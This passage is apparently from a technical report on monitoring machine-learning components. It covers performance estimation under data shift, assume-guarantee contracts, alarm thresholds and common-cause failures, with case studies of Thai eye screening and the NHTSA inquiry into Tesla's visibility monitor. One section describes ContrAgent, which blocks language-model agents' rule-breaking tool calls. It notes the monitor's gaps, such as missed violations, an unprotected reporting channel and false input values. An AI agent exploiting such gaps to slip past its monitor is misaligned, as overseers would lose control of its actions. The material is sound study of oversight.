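Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, make this correction separately for each class, which matters when one class is rare. If 1% of images contain a pedestrian, a classifier that always reports an empty road is 99% accurate but misses every pedestrian. Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model finds. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report estimation errors 43% lower than those of earlier methods for real-world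 classification, and over 50% lower for tasks that label each part of an image. They focus on changes in how the data are acquired, such as the use of a different scanner.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns estimates of this kind into a decision. The filter combines 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled data from before deployment, uses these signals to predict whether each answer is correct. The filter then compares the average prediction for a user's unlabelled data with the average for the test data. It starts from the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin, and outputs "suitable" only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive". This is the right default for a safety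 argument, because a shortage of data cannot produce approval.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images of land use, with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the user's data, and the filter returned "suitable" in none of these. It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller. On data from new places and times, it wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the cases in which accuracy had dropped.

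The shifts were real, but the number of experiments makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The experiments reuse 46 sets of user data and three trained versions of one model, in different combinations with the test data, so they are far from 29,000 independent trials.

The filter's formal guarantee requires its correctness predictions to be calibrated on the user's data as well as the test data, and nobody can check that without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest periodically labelling a small sample from the user and adjusting the margin:

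new margin = old margin + overestimate on test data − overestimate on user data

Suppose the agreed margin is 3 points and the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the test data, at 95%. On the user's data it estimates 92%, but a labelled sample shows 88%. The new margin is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, so the filter now requires an estimate of at least 96%. Subtracting the 4-point overestimate gives a true accuracy of 92%, which is the agreed limit.

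Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to covariate shift and average accuracy. They exclude safety-critical uses that need good performance on every input, and they assume that users supply honest, representative data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also warns that a model can remain confident in answers that concept shift has made wrong. In the scooter example, a classifier perfectly calibrated in world A would have an average confidence of 95% in both worlds, although its accuracy in world B is 85%.

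Within these limits, unlabelled checks are useful because they run on every batch with little effort and can give a warning long before anyone has collected labels. Many real faults, such as a dirty lens or a new hospital scanner, do change the inputs. The checks can also help engineers decide when to collect labels. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates accuracy as conditions change gradually and requests a limited number of labels to restore the estimate when it becomes unreliable. In the paper's experiments, this method used labels more effectively than other strategies.

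Engineers who requested labels only when the inputs looked unusual would request them no sooner in world B than in world A. To detect concept shift, they also need to label some randomly chosen inputs on a regular schedule, even when every check on the unlabelled data passes.

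## Designing a monitor for an assumption

An ordinary contract requires nothing of the system when its assumption fails. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a second requirement, so that the specification becomes

(if A then G) and (if not A then alarm)

On the drive at dusk, a classifier that misses the pedestrian still satisfies the first half vacuously, because the assumption does not hold. But the system violates the second half if no alarm sounds. A constant alarm would satisfy the second half, so the monitor must also stay silent while the assumption holds.

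One example is a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. It assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that every latitude is between −90 and 90, and that times never go backwards. The monitor checks these values after an input library has read them.

One version of the program reads a number at a time and skips line breaks. If a new sensor adds altitude to each line, this version reads the altitude as the next point's time and that point's time as its latitude. Some value soon falls outside its range, and the monitor raises an alarm. A second version reads a line at a time and ignores everything after the third number, so the extra altitude does no harm. But if the sensor stops sending line breaks, this version reads the whole journey as one line and keeps only the first point. The program then computes the wrong distance, and the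 monitor raises no alarm because every value it checks is valid.

Sokolsky and colleagues verified that the monitor raises no alarm on correct input in either version, but they could not show that it catches every harmful input. A count of the points at the end of the data would reveal the missing ones. A monitor that reads the raw input before the library processes it might also reveal them.

### Choosing an assumption that a monitor can check

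Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, advise engineers to choose assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs. Ideally, the assumption is also the weakest one that guarantees safety, but they accept a stronger one if it is easier to monitor or explain to a human operator. The taxiing monitor of Păsăreanu and colleagues involves a similar trade-off when it has to work without the aircraft's true position.

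For the dusk classifier, the weakest assumption is roughly that every pedestrian is lit well enough for the classifier to detect them. No instrument measures that, but a car can check that a light sensor on its roof reads at least 1,000 lux, about the level of an overcast day. This check also rules out some evening drives on which the classifier would have worked.

A stronger assumption preserves the safety argument only if it implies the weaker one. Here it may not, because the roof can be in sunshine while a pedestrian stands in the shadow of a bridge. The safety case then needs another assumption that links the sensor reading to the light on the pedestrian.

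Some properties have no practical monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a property may depend on hidden physical states or on the future, or may take too long to evaluate. Other properties have no monitor because nobody has written them down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Only 8.5% of the labels assigned to these assumptions concern sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. One surveyed paper makes a sensing assumption that a simple counter can monitor, namely that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing.

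When no single check covers an assumption, engineers can split it into parts that together imply it. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give each part a monitor that estimates the probability that the part holds. If safety requires two parts to hold, the simplest combination multiplies their estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. In a study of a car climbing a hill, the product ranked safe cases above unsafe ones 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors. Engineers need to calibrate each monitor on recorded runs where they know whether the assumption held, so its estimates depend on how closely those runs resemble operation.

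### From a signal to an alarm

Once engineers have an assumption they can monitor, the design has five steps:

1. Choose a signal that stands in for the assumption.
2. Set the threshold at which the signal triggers an alarm.
3. Measure how often the monitor misses a failure and how often it raises a false alarm.
4. Compare the time it needs with the time before harm occurs.
5. Define the fallback.

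*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) compares monitors that read a component's inputs, internal values or outputs. Simple checks on input images are good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at finding unfamiliar objects. Input monitors work best when the operating conditions are clearly defined and the component rarely fails within them. The paper also reports that published results conflict, and that several methods that did well in their original papers did badly in a later comparison. Engineers therefore have to measure a monitor on their own system.

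Setting the threshold also takes data. If engineers set it at the highest score from five normal runs, a sixth normal run has a 1-in-6 chance of exceeding it, so the false-alarm rate is about 17%. A rate of 10% would take nine runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tests failure monitors for robots, gives no false-alarm rate for its real robot because five calibration runs were too few. In simulation, the rate stayed near its target, at 8% to 9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several changes in conditions combined. Engineers who use a threshold are therefore also assuming that normal operation still resembles the calibration runs.

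### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the assumption fails in 1 of every 1,000 hours of driving. The monitor catches 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. Over 100,000 hours, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption fails (100 hours) | 95 | 5 |
| Assumption holds (99,900 hours) | 999 | 98,901 |

About 91% of the alarms (999 of 1,094) are false. The monitor is accurate in both kinds of hour, but hours in which the assumption holds are so common that they produce most of the alarms. In a foggier region where the assumption fails in 1 of 100 hours, the same monitor would produce 950 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 51% would be false. A driver who has learned to ignore the alarm in the first region may keep ignoring it in the second.

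The unit of the 1% false-alarm rate also matters. If the rate applied to each image from a camera that takes 30 images a second, the car would have about 1,080 false alarms an hour.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates a monitor's effects into safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. In the example, the 95 catches can produce a safety gain, the 5 misses leave a residual hazard, and the 999 false alarms reduce availability. Whether 5 unprotected hours are acceptable depends on the system's risk budget. If every catch prevents the harm, the monitor prevents 95 harms and causes 999 interruptions, so it is worth having only if an unprotected failure is at least 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That is likely if the false alarm is a chime, but less certain if it makes the car brake hard on a motorway.

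*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for simulated robot arms, assuming that each alarm stops the robot and restarts its task. Even an ideal monitor that identified every failure immediately would lose more time to restarts than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. Conventional measures of accuracy and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the monitors beat the policy of never intervening. Stopping a failed run saved only time in this study, so a monitor that prevents injuries could justify far more false alarms.

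Engineers also need evidence for the monitor's catch rate. If it catches all the failures in 20 independent trials, they can claim with 95% confidence only that its catch rate is at least about 86%, because a monitor with an 86% catch rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To claim a 95% catch rate with the same confidence, they need 59 trials without a miss. Waiting for 59 natural failures would take about 59,000 hours of driving, so they have to create failures, for example by covering the lens or driving in artificial fog. The result applies to natural failures only if the artificial ones resemble them.

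### Warning time and the fallback

An accurate alarm can still come too late. Unless the driver brakes, a car travelling at 30 metres a second in fog with 60 metres of visibility reaches an obstacle 2 seconds after it comes into view. Firm braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², stops the car in 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres. That leaves about 4 metres, or an eighth of a second, for the monitor to detect the problem and the driver to react.

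The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog before any obstacle appears. If detection and reaction take 2 seconds together, the car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

2v + v²/16 ≤ 60

which gives a limit of about 18.9 metres a second, or 68 km/h. A suitable fallback would slow the car to that speed as soon as visibility drops to 60 metres, and further on a wet road.

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) requires a monitor to predict a safety violation early enough for the system or its user to prevent it. Evaluations often use weaker definitions of "early". In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, an alarm is early if it comes before the shortest successful run would have finished, which may be after the failure has become irreversible. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures alarm times from the start of the failure.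 By this measure, an existing monitor for robots was late on average in three of four settings, and in one of them the average delay was 27% of the length of the run. The paper's own monitor usually raised its alarm slightly before the failure began. A language model labeled when each failure began, so these timings depend on the accuracy of its labels.

The latest point at which an alarm is still useful depends on the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of each simulated robot at regular intervals, then restarted it from those states with different responses. Of 66 failed runs with one robot controller, only 14 had a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. When they added a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases the object if necessary and pulls back, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the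 same script made recovery less likely.

Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller operates only while a monitor finds the safety conditions satisfied. Otherwise, a simpler controller takes over, which might brake, hover or restrict the speed. Engineers have verified that this fallback is safe within stated limits, but it also relies on assumptions. Handing over to a driver assumes that the driver is paying attention, and stopping assumes that the vehicle is somewhere safe to stop. A fallback that uses the camera to steer to the roadside is of little use if the monitor triggered it because the camera images were unusable.

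### Monitors that fail with the component

A monitor that reads the same camera as the classifier can fail at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event disables both the component and its protection. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a sensor and its guard that rely on similar input data. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers have to analyse both common causes and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other. But many monitors for robot perception use the same input as the system they check (*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, 2021).

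Suppose mud on the shared lens causes 20 of the 100 failures in the earlier example, and the monitor catches none of these. If it still catches 95% of the other 80, it catches 76 and misses 24, almost five times as many as before. Tests that varied only the light would still give a detection rate of 95%.

Redundant sensors have the same weakness. Suppose a car needs at least one of two sensors, and each has a 90% chance of working. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99%. If they always fail together, for example because of fog, the chance is 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that their calculations may not be conservative when assumptions share a cause of failure.

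The table compares three ways to obtain evidence beyond a single reading.

| Check | Example | What it can miss | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | A laser scanner confirms whether the road is clear | Faults that affect both sensors, such as thick fog | The second sensor works and does not fail for the same reason |
| Physical plausibility | Engine speed agrees with road speed and gear | Wrong values that are physically possible | The physical model and the other readings are correct |
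| Agreement over time | A detected car does not vanish for one frame | The same mistake in every frame | Errors come and go |

An independent sensor gives the strongest evidence because it can reveal an error that looks normal in the camera image. Checking the detector with a separate method also helps. In *Safe Perception* (2022), a monitor compared a learned object detector's output with data on which areas were occupied, and flagged every object the detector had missed. The monitor also cut false detections from 224 to 179 when the detector was set to report many doubtful objects, but false detections increased at more selective settings. A monitor that uses the same scanner as the detector is still exposed to faults in that scanner.

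Plausibility checks take little compute, but a failed check may not identify the faulty part. If engine speed and road speed disagree, either sensor could be wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) shows that this ambiguity can remain even when five units check each other, because two different sets of faulty units can produce the same pattern of passes and failures. Such a pattern is enough to justify stopping, but it doesn't show which sensor to trust.

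Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* describes a video check that examines about ten recent frames and raises an alarm if a car appears, disappears and reappears. *TRIM* (2026) tracks a laser-based detector's internal values over several frames, and found that this identified missed objects better than an otherwise matched single-frame monitor. Neither method solves the problem of steady errors, because a classifier that misses a pedestrian in every frame is consistent. Waiting for more frames also uses up warning time.

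Checking a system's outputs against each other has the same limit. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its written reasoning. One group of these monitors flagged 5 or 6 of 9 unsafe plans and 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. A separate set contained five unsafe plans that matched the reasoning. The paper treats these as undetectable by a consistency monitor and does not count the few alarms they triggered as detections.

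### Estimating failures when the situation is uncertain

To decide which conditions should trigger a fallback, engineers need to know where the component fails. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keep a separate estimate for each. The car may not be certain which situation it is in, so CUBICS divides each observation between them:

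new count for a situation = old count + probability of that situation

If there is an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog. With a neutral starting point, the estimated chance of detection in each situation is

(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector and a public set of annotated driving images. Across all conditions, the detector found 65% of the people. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and CUBICS estimates the detection rate there at 25%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 45%, assuming the cases are independent. Even the top of that range is well below the overall figure, which is a good reason to restrict the detector's use in fog while engineers collect more data.

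The evidence for the divided update is weaker. In a simulation of 5,000 cycles, the estimates approached the known failure rates in eight situations, but the software always had the true situation, so it never had to divide an observation. Dividing can bias the result. Suppose day and night are equally common, the detector misses 10% of people by day and 50% at night, and the car identifies the situation correctly 80% of the time. If it assigns a probability of 80% to its choice each time, an observation made by day adds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to the daytime count on average, and one made at night adds 0.32. The estimated miss rate by day then approaches

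0.68 × 10% + 0.32 × 50% = 22.8%

and the estimate for night approaches 37.2%. More data would make CUBICS more confident in these wrong figures.

Herd and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong situation labels by moving clear-day results into rarer situations. They conclude that such errors mainly make the separate estimates more like a single overall estimate, but the effect on a rare situation can be large. The set has 4,242 clear-day cases, with a detection rate of 65%. By the paper's formulas, moving just 1% of them into fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimated detection rate for that situation from 25% to 51% and reduce its stated uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

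CUBICS therefore relies on the assumptions that the situation labels are accurate, the list of situations is complete, and the failure rate within each situation is stable. It never discounts old observations, so a detector that has recently become worse can keep a favorable estimate. It also needs labels to distinguish a detection from a miss, and these aren't available in a car in ordinary use.

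### Separating failed assumptions from broken guarantees

When something goes wrong, engineers also need to know whether the contract's assumption or its guarantee failed. ContrAgent (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026) makes this distinction for language-model agents that use software tools. It records the agent's tool calls and their results, and checks them against fixed rules without using another language model.

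For an agent that issues refunds, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and reports a broken guarantee. If the service fails to supply valid authorisation, a suitable rule can report a failed assumption instead. Engineers would repair the agent in the first case and the service in the second. ContrAgent implements the alarm form of the contract by blocking the event in both cases.

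Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. "Safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that the system blocked, and "success" is the share of permitted tasks that it completed.

| Method | Safety | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 32% | 91% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 94% | 64% |
| Second language model checks each call | 98% | 24% |
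| ContrAgent | 98% | 90% |

With a weaker agent, safety fell to 45% when the rules were only in the instructions, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent did less well on 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the rules, detecting about 75% of them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to gaps in the contracts. Anyone using a monitor of this kind must assume that its rules cover the harmful actions.

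None of the four benchmarks in the paper measures how often ContrAgent correctly attributes a failure to the agent or its environment. The attribution depends on what the rules can check. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully, and protecting the reporting channel is outside the paper's scope. Even a faithful report can contain a false value. If the policy service returned a limit of $420 instead of $42, the $50 refund could go through.

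## Two data-quality checks observed in the field: eye clinics and driver assistance

Most of the evidence about monitors comes from simulations and recorded data, but two data-quality checks have been observed in everyday use. In Thai clinics, a Google system checked whether each photograph of a patient's eye was clear enough to assess, and it rejected many of them. In Tesla cars, a monitor checks whether the cameras have a clear view of the road. The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether this monitor misses glare, fog and dust.

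### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses typically emailed the normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the results took another week or two. Google's learned component could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

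The safety argument for a system that screens retinal photographs for disease assumes that each photograph is clear enough to reveal any disease. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, so its accuracy on those scans was weak evidence of its accuracy on blurred or dark ones. The system therefore rejected any image below a quality threshold as "ungradable". The patient was then referred to a specialist at another clinic, which required a visit on another day.

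To find out how this worked in practice, Beede and colleagues regularly visited eleven clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses, while a related study measured the system's performance (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The MIT Technology Review article doesn't give the total number of images, and the share of patients affected can differ from the share of images rejected. Suppose a clinic takes one photo of each eye, the system rejects 20% of the photos, and one rejected photo is enough for a referral. Then 20% of patients need a referral if every patient with a rejected photo has both rejected, but 40% do if no patient has more than one rejected.

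Working conditions explain many of the rejections. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the lighting varied between clinics. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. The review does not explain the range, but if it reflects differences between clinics, an overall figure of a fifth would be as misleading as the pooled error rate for bright and dark taxiway images. A clinic that loses 39% of its images may need a darker room or a better-maintained camera more than a different model.

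The number of mistaken rejections is harder to establish. Nurses believed some rejected scans showed no disease, but a dark area can hide damage and make a scan look healthy. Beede also notes that clinicians judge which images are gradable differently depending on their equipment and experience. The check therefore had no agreed ground truth. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who develops a similar system, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time and that an AI system should fit into a process where people discuss uncertain cases.

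A referral was a serious inconvenience for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking rejected images and sometimes tried to edit them. Editing could undermine the safety argument, because brightening a dark image might get it past the threshold without recovering detail the camera failed to record. Another assumption was a working internet connection, because the system processed images remotely. One nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

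According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. If they most often discouraged patients who would have found a referral difficult, the study would understate the burden on the whole population.

Google changed the fallback in response. Under the amended research protocol, eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records, and the clinic no longer referred the patient automatically. According to Beede, this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The team was also considering training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images better, according to MIT Technology Review.

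### Accuracy in the larger Thai study

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so it was under way before Beede and colleagues published their fieldwork, although its own results came out later. It is probably the performance study that the fieldwork accompanied. Its results are therefore not a separate test of a system that Google had already improved.

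The system gave its results and referral recommendations in real time, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The researchers compared the system's results and the regional specialists' readings with a reference diagnosis from other retina specialists. The table shows the results for sight-threatening disease, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Google's system | Regional specialists |
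|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% (93.0–96.2) | 93.5% (91.7–95.0) |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients found) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity (share of other patients cleared) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |

Out of 1,000 patients with sight-threatening disease, the system would miss about 86 and the specialists about 152. If their misses were independent and a positive result from either led to a referral, only about 13 patients would not be referred. The real number is probably higher, because a poor photograph can hide disease from both the system and the specialists.

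These figures do not show whether the quality check worked well. The study reports 2,412 referrals (31.5% of patients) for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight combined, so that total does not show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph. The researchers also excluded patients if nobody could photograph either eye, so the accuracy figures do not apply to them.

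Yuan and Lee (2022) describe several advantages of the system as "implied but unproven" in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study. One is that software judges more objectively than time-pressed health workers whether an image is ungradable. They also point out that detecting more disease helps patients only if the local health service can treat them.

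The system is still in use. Google calls it Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA), and its partner Verily received European certification for it in 2018, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Google Research reports that patients screened through its partnerships now receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. Retinal Physician lists three eye-screening systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, all from other companies.

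### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Any safety argument for FSD now has to assume that the cameras have a clear enough view to detect what is ahead.

Tesla developed a monitor called the degradation detection system to check this assumption, and installed it through a software update. The monitor is supposed to warn the driver, who is the fallback, when the view becomes too poor.

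On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

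NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the number of deaths was still one. The investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

The alleged defect also became more specific, and the investigation now concentrates on the degradation detection system. In 2024 NHTSA described a failure of FSD's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

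In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Because the detector and the monitor both depend on the cameras, glare could disable both at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

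In the nine known crashes, one person died and one injury was reported. These crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often FSD drives through glare or fog. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The investigation therefore also depends on data quality, since counting a relevant crash requires correct records that FSD was in use and that visibility was poor.

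Tesla has changed the monitor since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

That result is modest evidence for the update. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash, and the analysis gives no indication that the update would have made a difference in the other six. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample of all such crashes, the share that the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. An analysis of crashes also cannot show how many false alarms the update would cause on ordinary drives. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns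 covered both the original and the updated system.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests. Many are for the evidence that a safety case for this monitor would need.

Several concern timing. For conditions in which FSD hands control to the driver, NHTSA wants to know the time between:

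- an obstruction to visibility first coming into view and the system recognising it;
- the system recognising it and deciding whether to stay engaged;
- the system first detecting it and alerting the driver;
- the alert and FSD disengaging.

It also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash. Separate figures would show where any delay occurs.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla cannot answer this from the monitor's alarms alone, because an unrecognised condition produces no alarm. Tesla would need recordings where people or other instruments had established that visibility was poor.

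NHTSA also asks about the data behind the monitor. It requests the sizes of the training, validation and test sets for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that the monitor is itself a learned component. If so, it needs its own data-quality assumptions. NHTSA asks how many examples in each set show fog, glare or airborne dust, and requests ten random examples of every condition that triggers the monitor. It also asks for the alarm threshold and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and cases where the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

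In the letter, NHTSA investigates whether Tesla weakened the warnings. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and asks for any tests of how this affected drivers. It also asks about every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether the change caused more missed detections.

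NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also quotes public statements about FSD and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over in fog before an alert sounds, which makes a late or missing alert more dangerous.

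Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In early December the investigation appeared to still be open, with no sign of a recall. NHTSA has not found a defect in the cars. Its letter refers to an "alleged defect", and the 2026 documents say the available data "raise concerns".

### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* presents Musk's case for removing radar and the case against it. Musk argues that when radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on, and a wrong choice can be dangerous. For example, a car might brake for a radar reflection from a harmless object even though the camera image shows a clear road.

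Tesla also says it has improved the cameras' data. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works as Tesla describes, it would make the assumption true more often, so the car would depend less on the monitor. It would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results, the software and hardware versions that have the feature, and its view of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

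The argument about disagreement is stronger for steering and braking than for monitoring. The software needs a single estimate of what is ahead to steer, but it can warn the driver after detecting a disagreement, without deciding which sensor is wrong. A second sensor would still have drawbacks, including more false alarms, and it would help only if it kept working in conditions where the cameras fail.

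In its letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying only on cameras. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents in the letter, so the title is not evidence that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was unsafe.

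### Which errors people notice

The clinics discovered their problem quickly because every rejection immediately affected a nurse who could see the picture and a patient who was waiting for an answer. When a car's monitor misses glare, usually nothing happens, because the road is clear or the driver is watching. Suppose the monitor misses glare 1,000 times, and in one of those cases there is an obstacle ahead and the driver does not react. The company learns of only that failure, because the other 999 look like normal drives.

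Both systems can make both kinds of error, however.

| Error | Immediate effect | How people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic rejects a usable image | Unnecessary referral or retake | The nurse may object at once; a specialist can review the image |
| Clinic accepts an unusable image | Disease may go undetected | Another reader or a later examination finds the disease |
| Car warns of poor visibility when the view is clear | Unnecessary alert or takeover | The driver notices at once |
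| Car does not warn when the view is poor | Usually none | A crash or near miss, or a review of recordings |

Drivers also notice unnecessary braking at once. On the day NHTSA sent its letter about visibility, it closed a separate evaluation, opened in 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The report does not connect that braking to the visibility monitor.

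The Thai researchers could measure missed disease because specialists read every image, including those the system had cleared. Reviewing a random sample takes less work. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of 20,258 English screening visits in which people checked all the positive results and a random 10% of the negative ones. If 100 of 10,000 negative results were wrong, a 10% sample would contain about 10 of them. From those 10, the programme could estimate a total of roughly 50 to 180 misses.

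A random sample works less well for cars because missed degradation is rarer. In the earlier example, an assumption fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 5% of these failures, so there is one miss every 20,000 hours on average. A random sample of 1,000 hours would have a 95% chance of containing no misses. Engineers would do better to select drives using information that does not come from the cameras. They can use the time and the car's position and direction to calculate when it was heading into a low sun, and they can use weather station data to identify fog. People could then label those recordings and count how often the monitor missed degradation.

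Without such a search, visible errors can distort how developers set the threshold. Nurses complain about rejected images and drivers about needless alerts, which pushes developers to make the check less strict. Loosening a given monitor usually produces more misses, which few people report. Answers to NHTSA's questions about the softer alert and the attempts to reduce false detections would show whether this happened at Tesla, but the agency has not said that it did.

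Google changed the research protocol so that a specialist could review a doubtful image after the patient had gone home. The clinic could then spare patients many unnecessary journeys without relaxing the threshold for image quality. Later review would not help a driver in fog, because the car needs a response within seconds.

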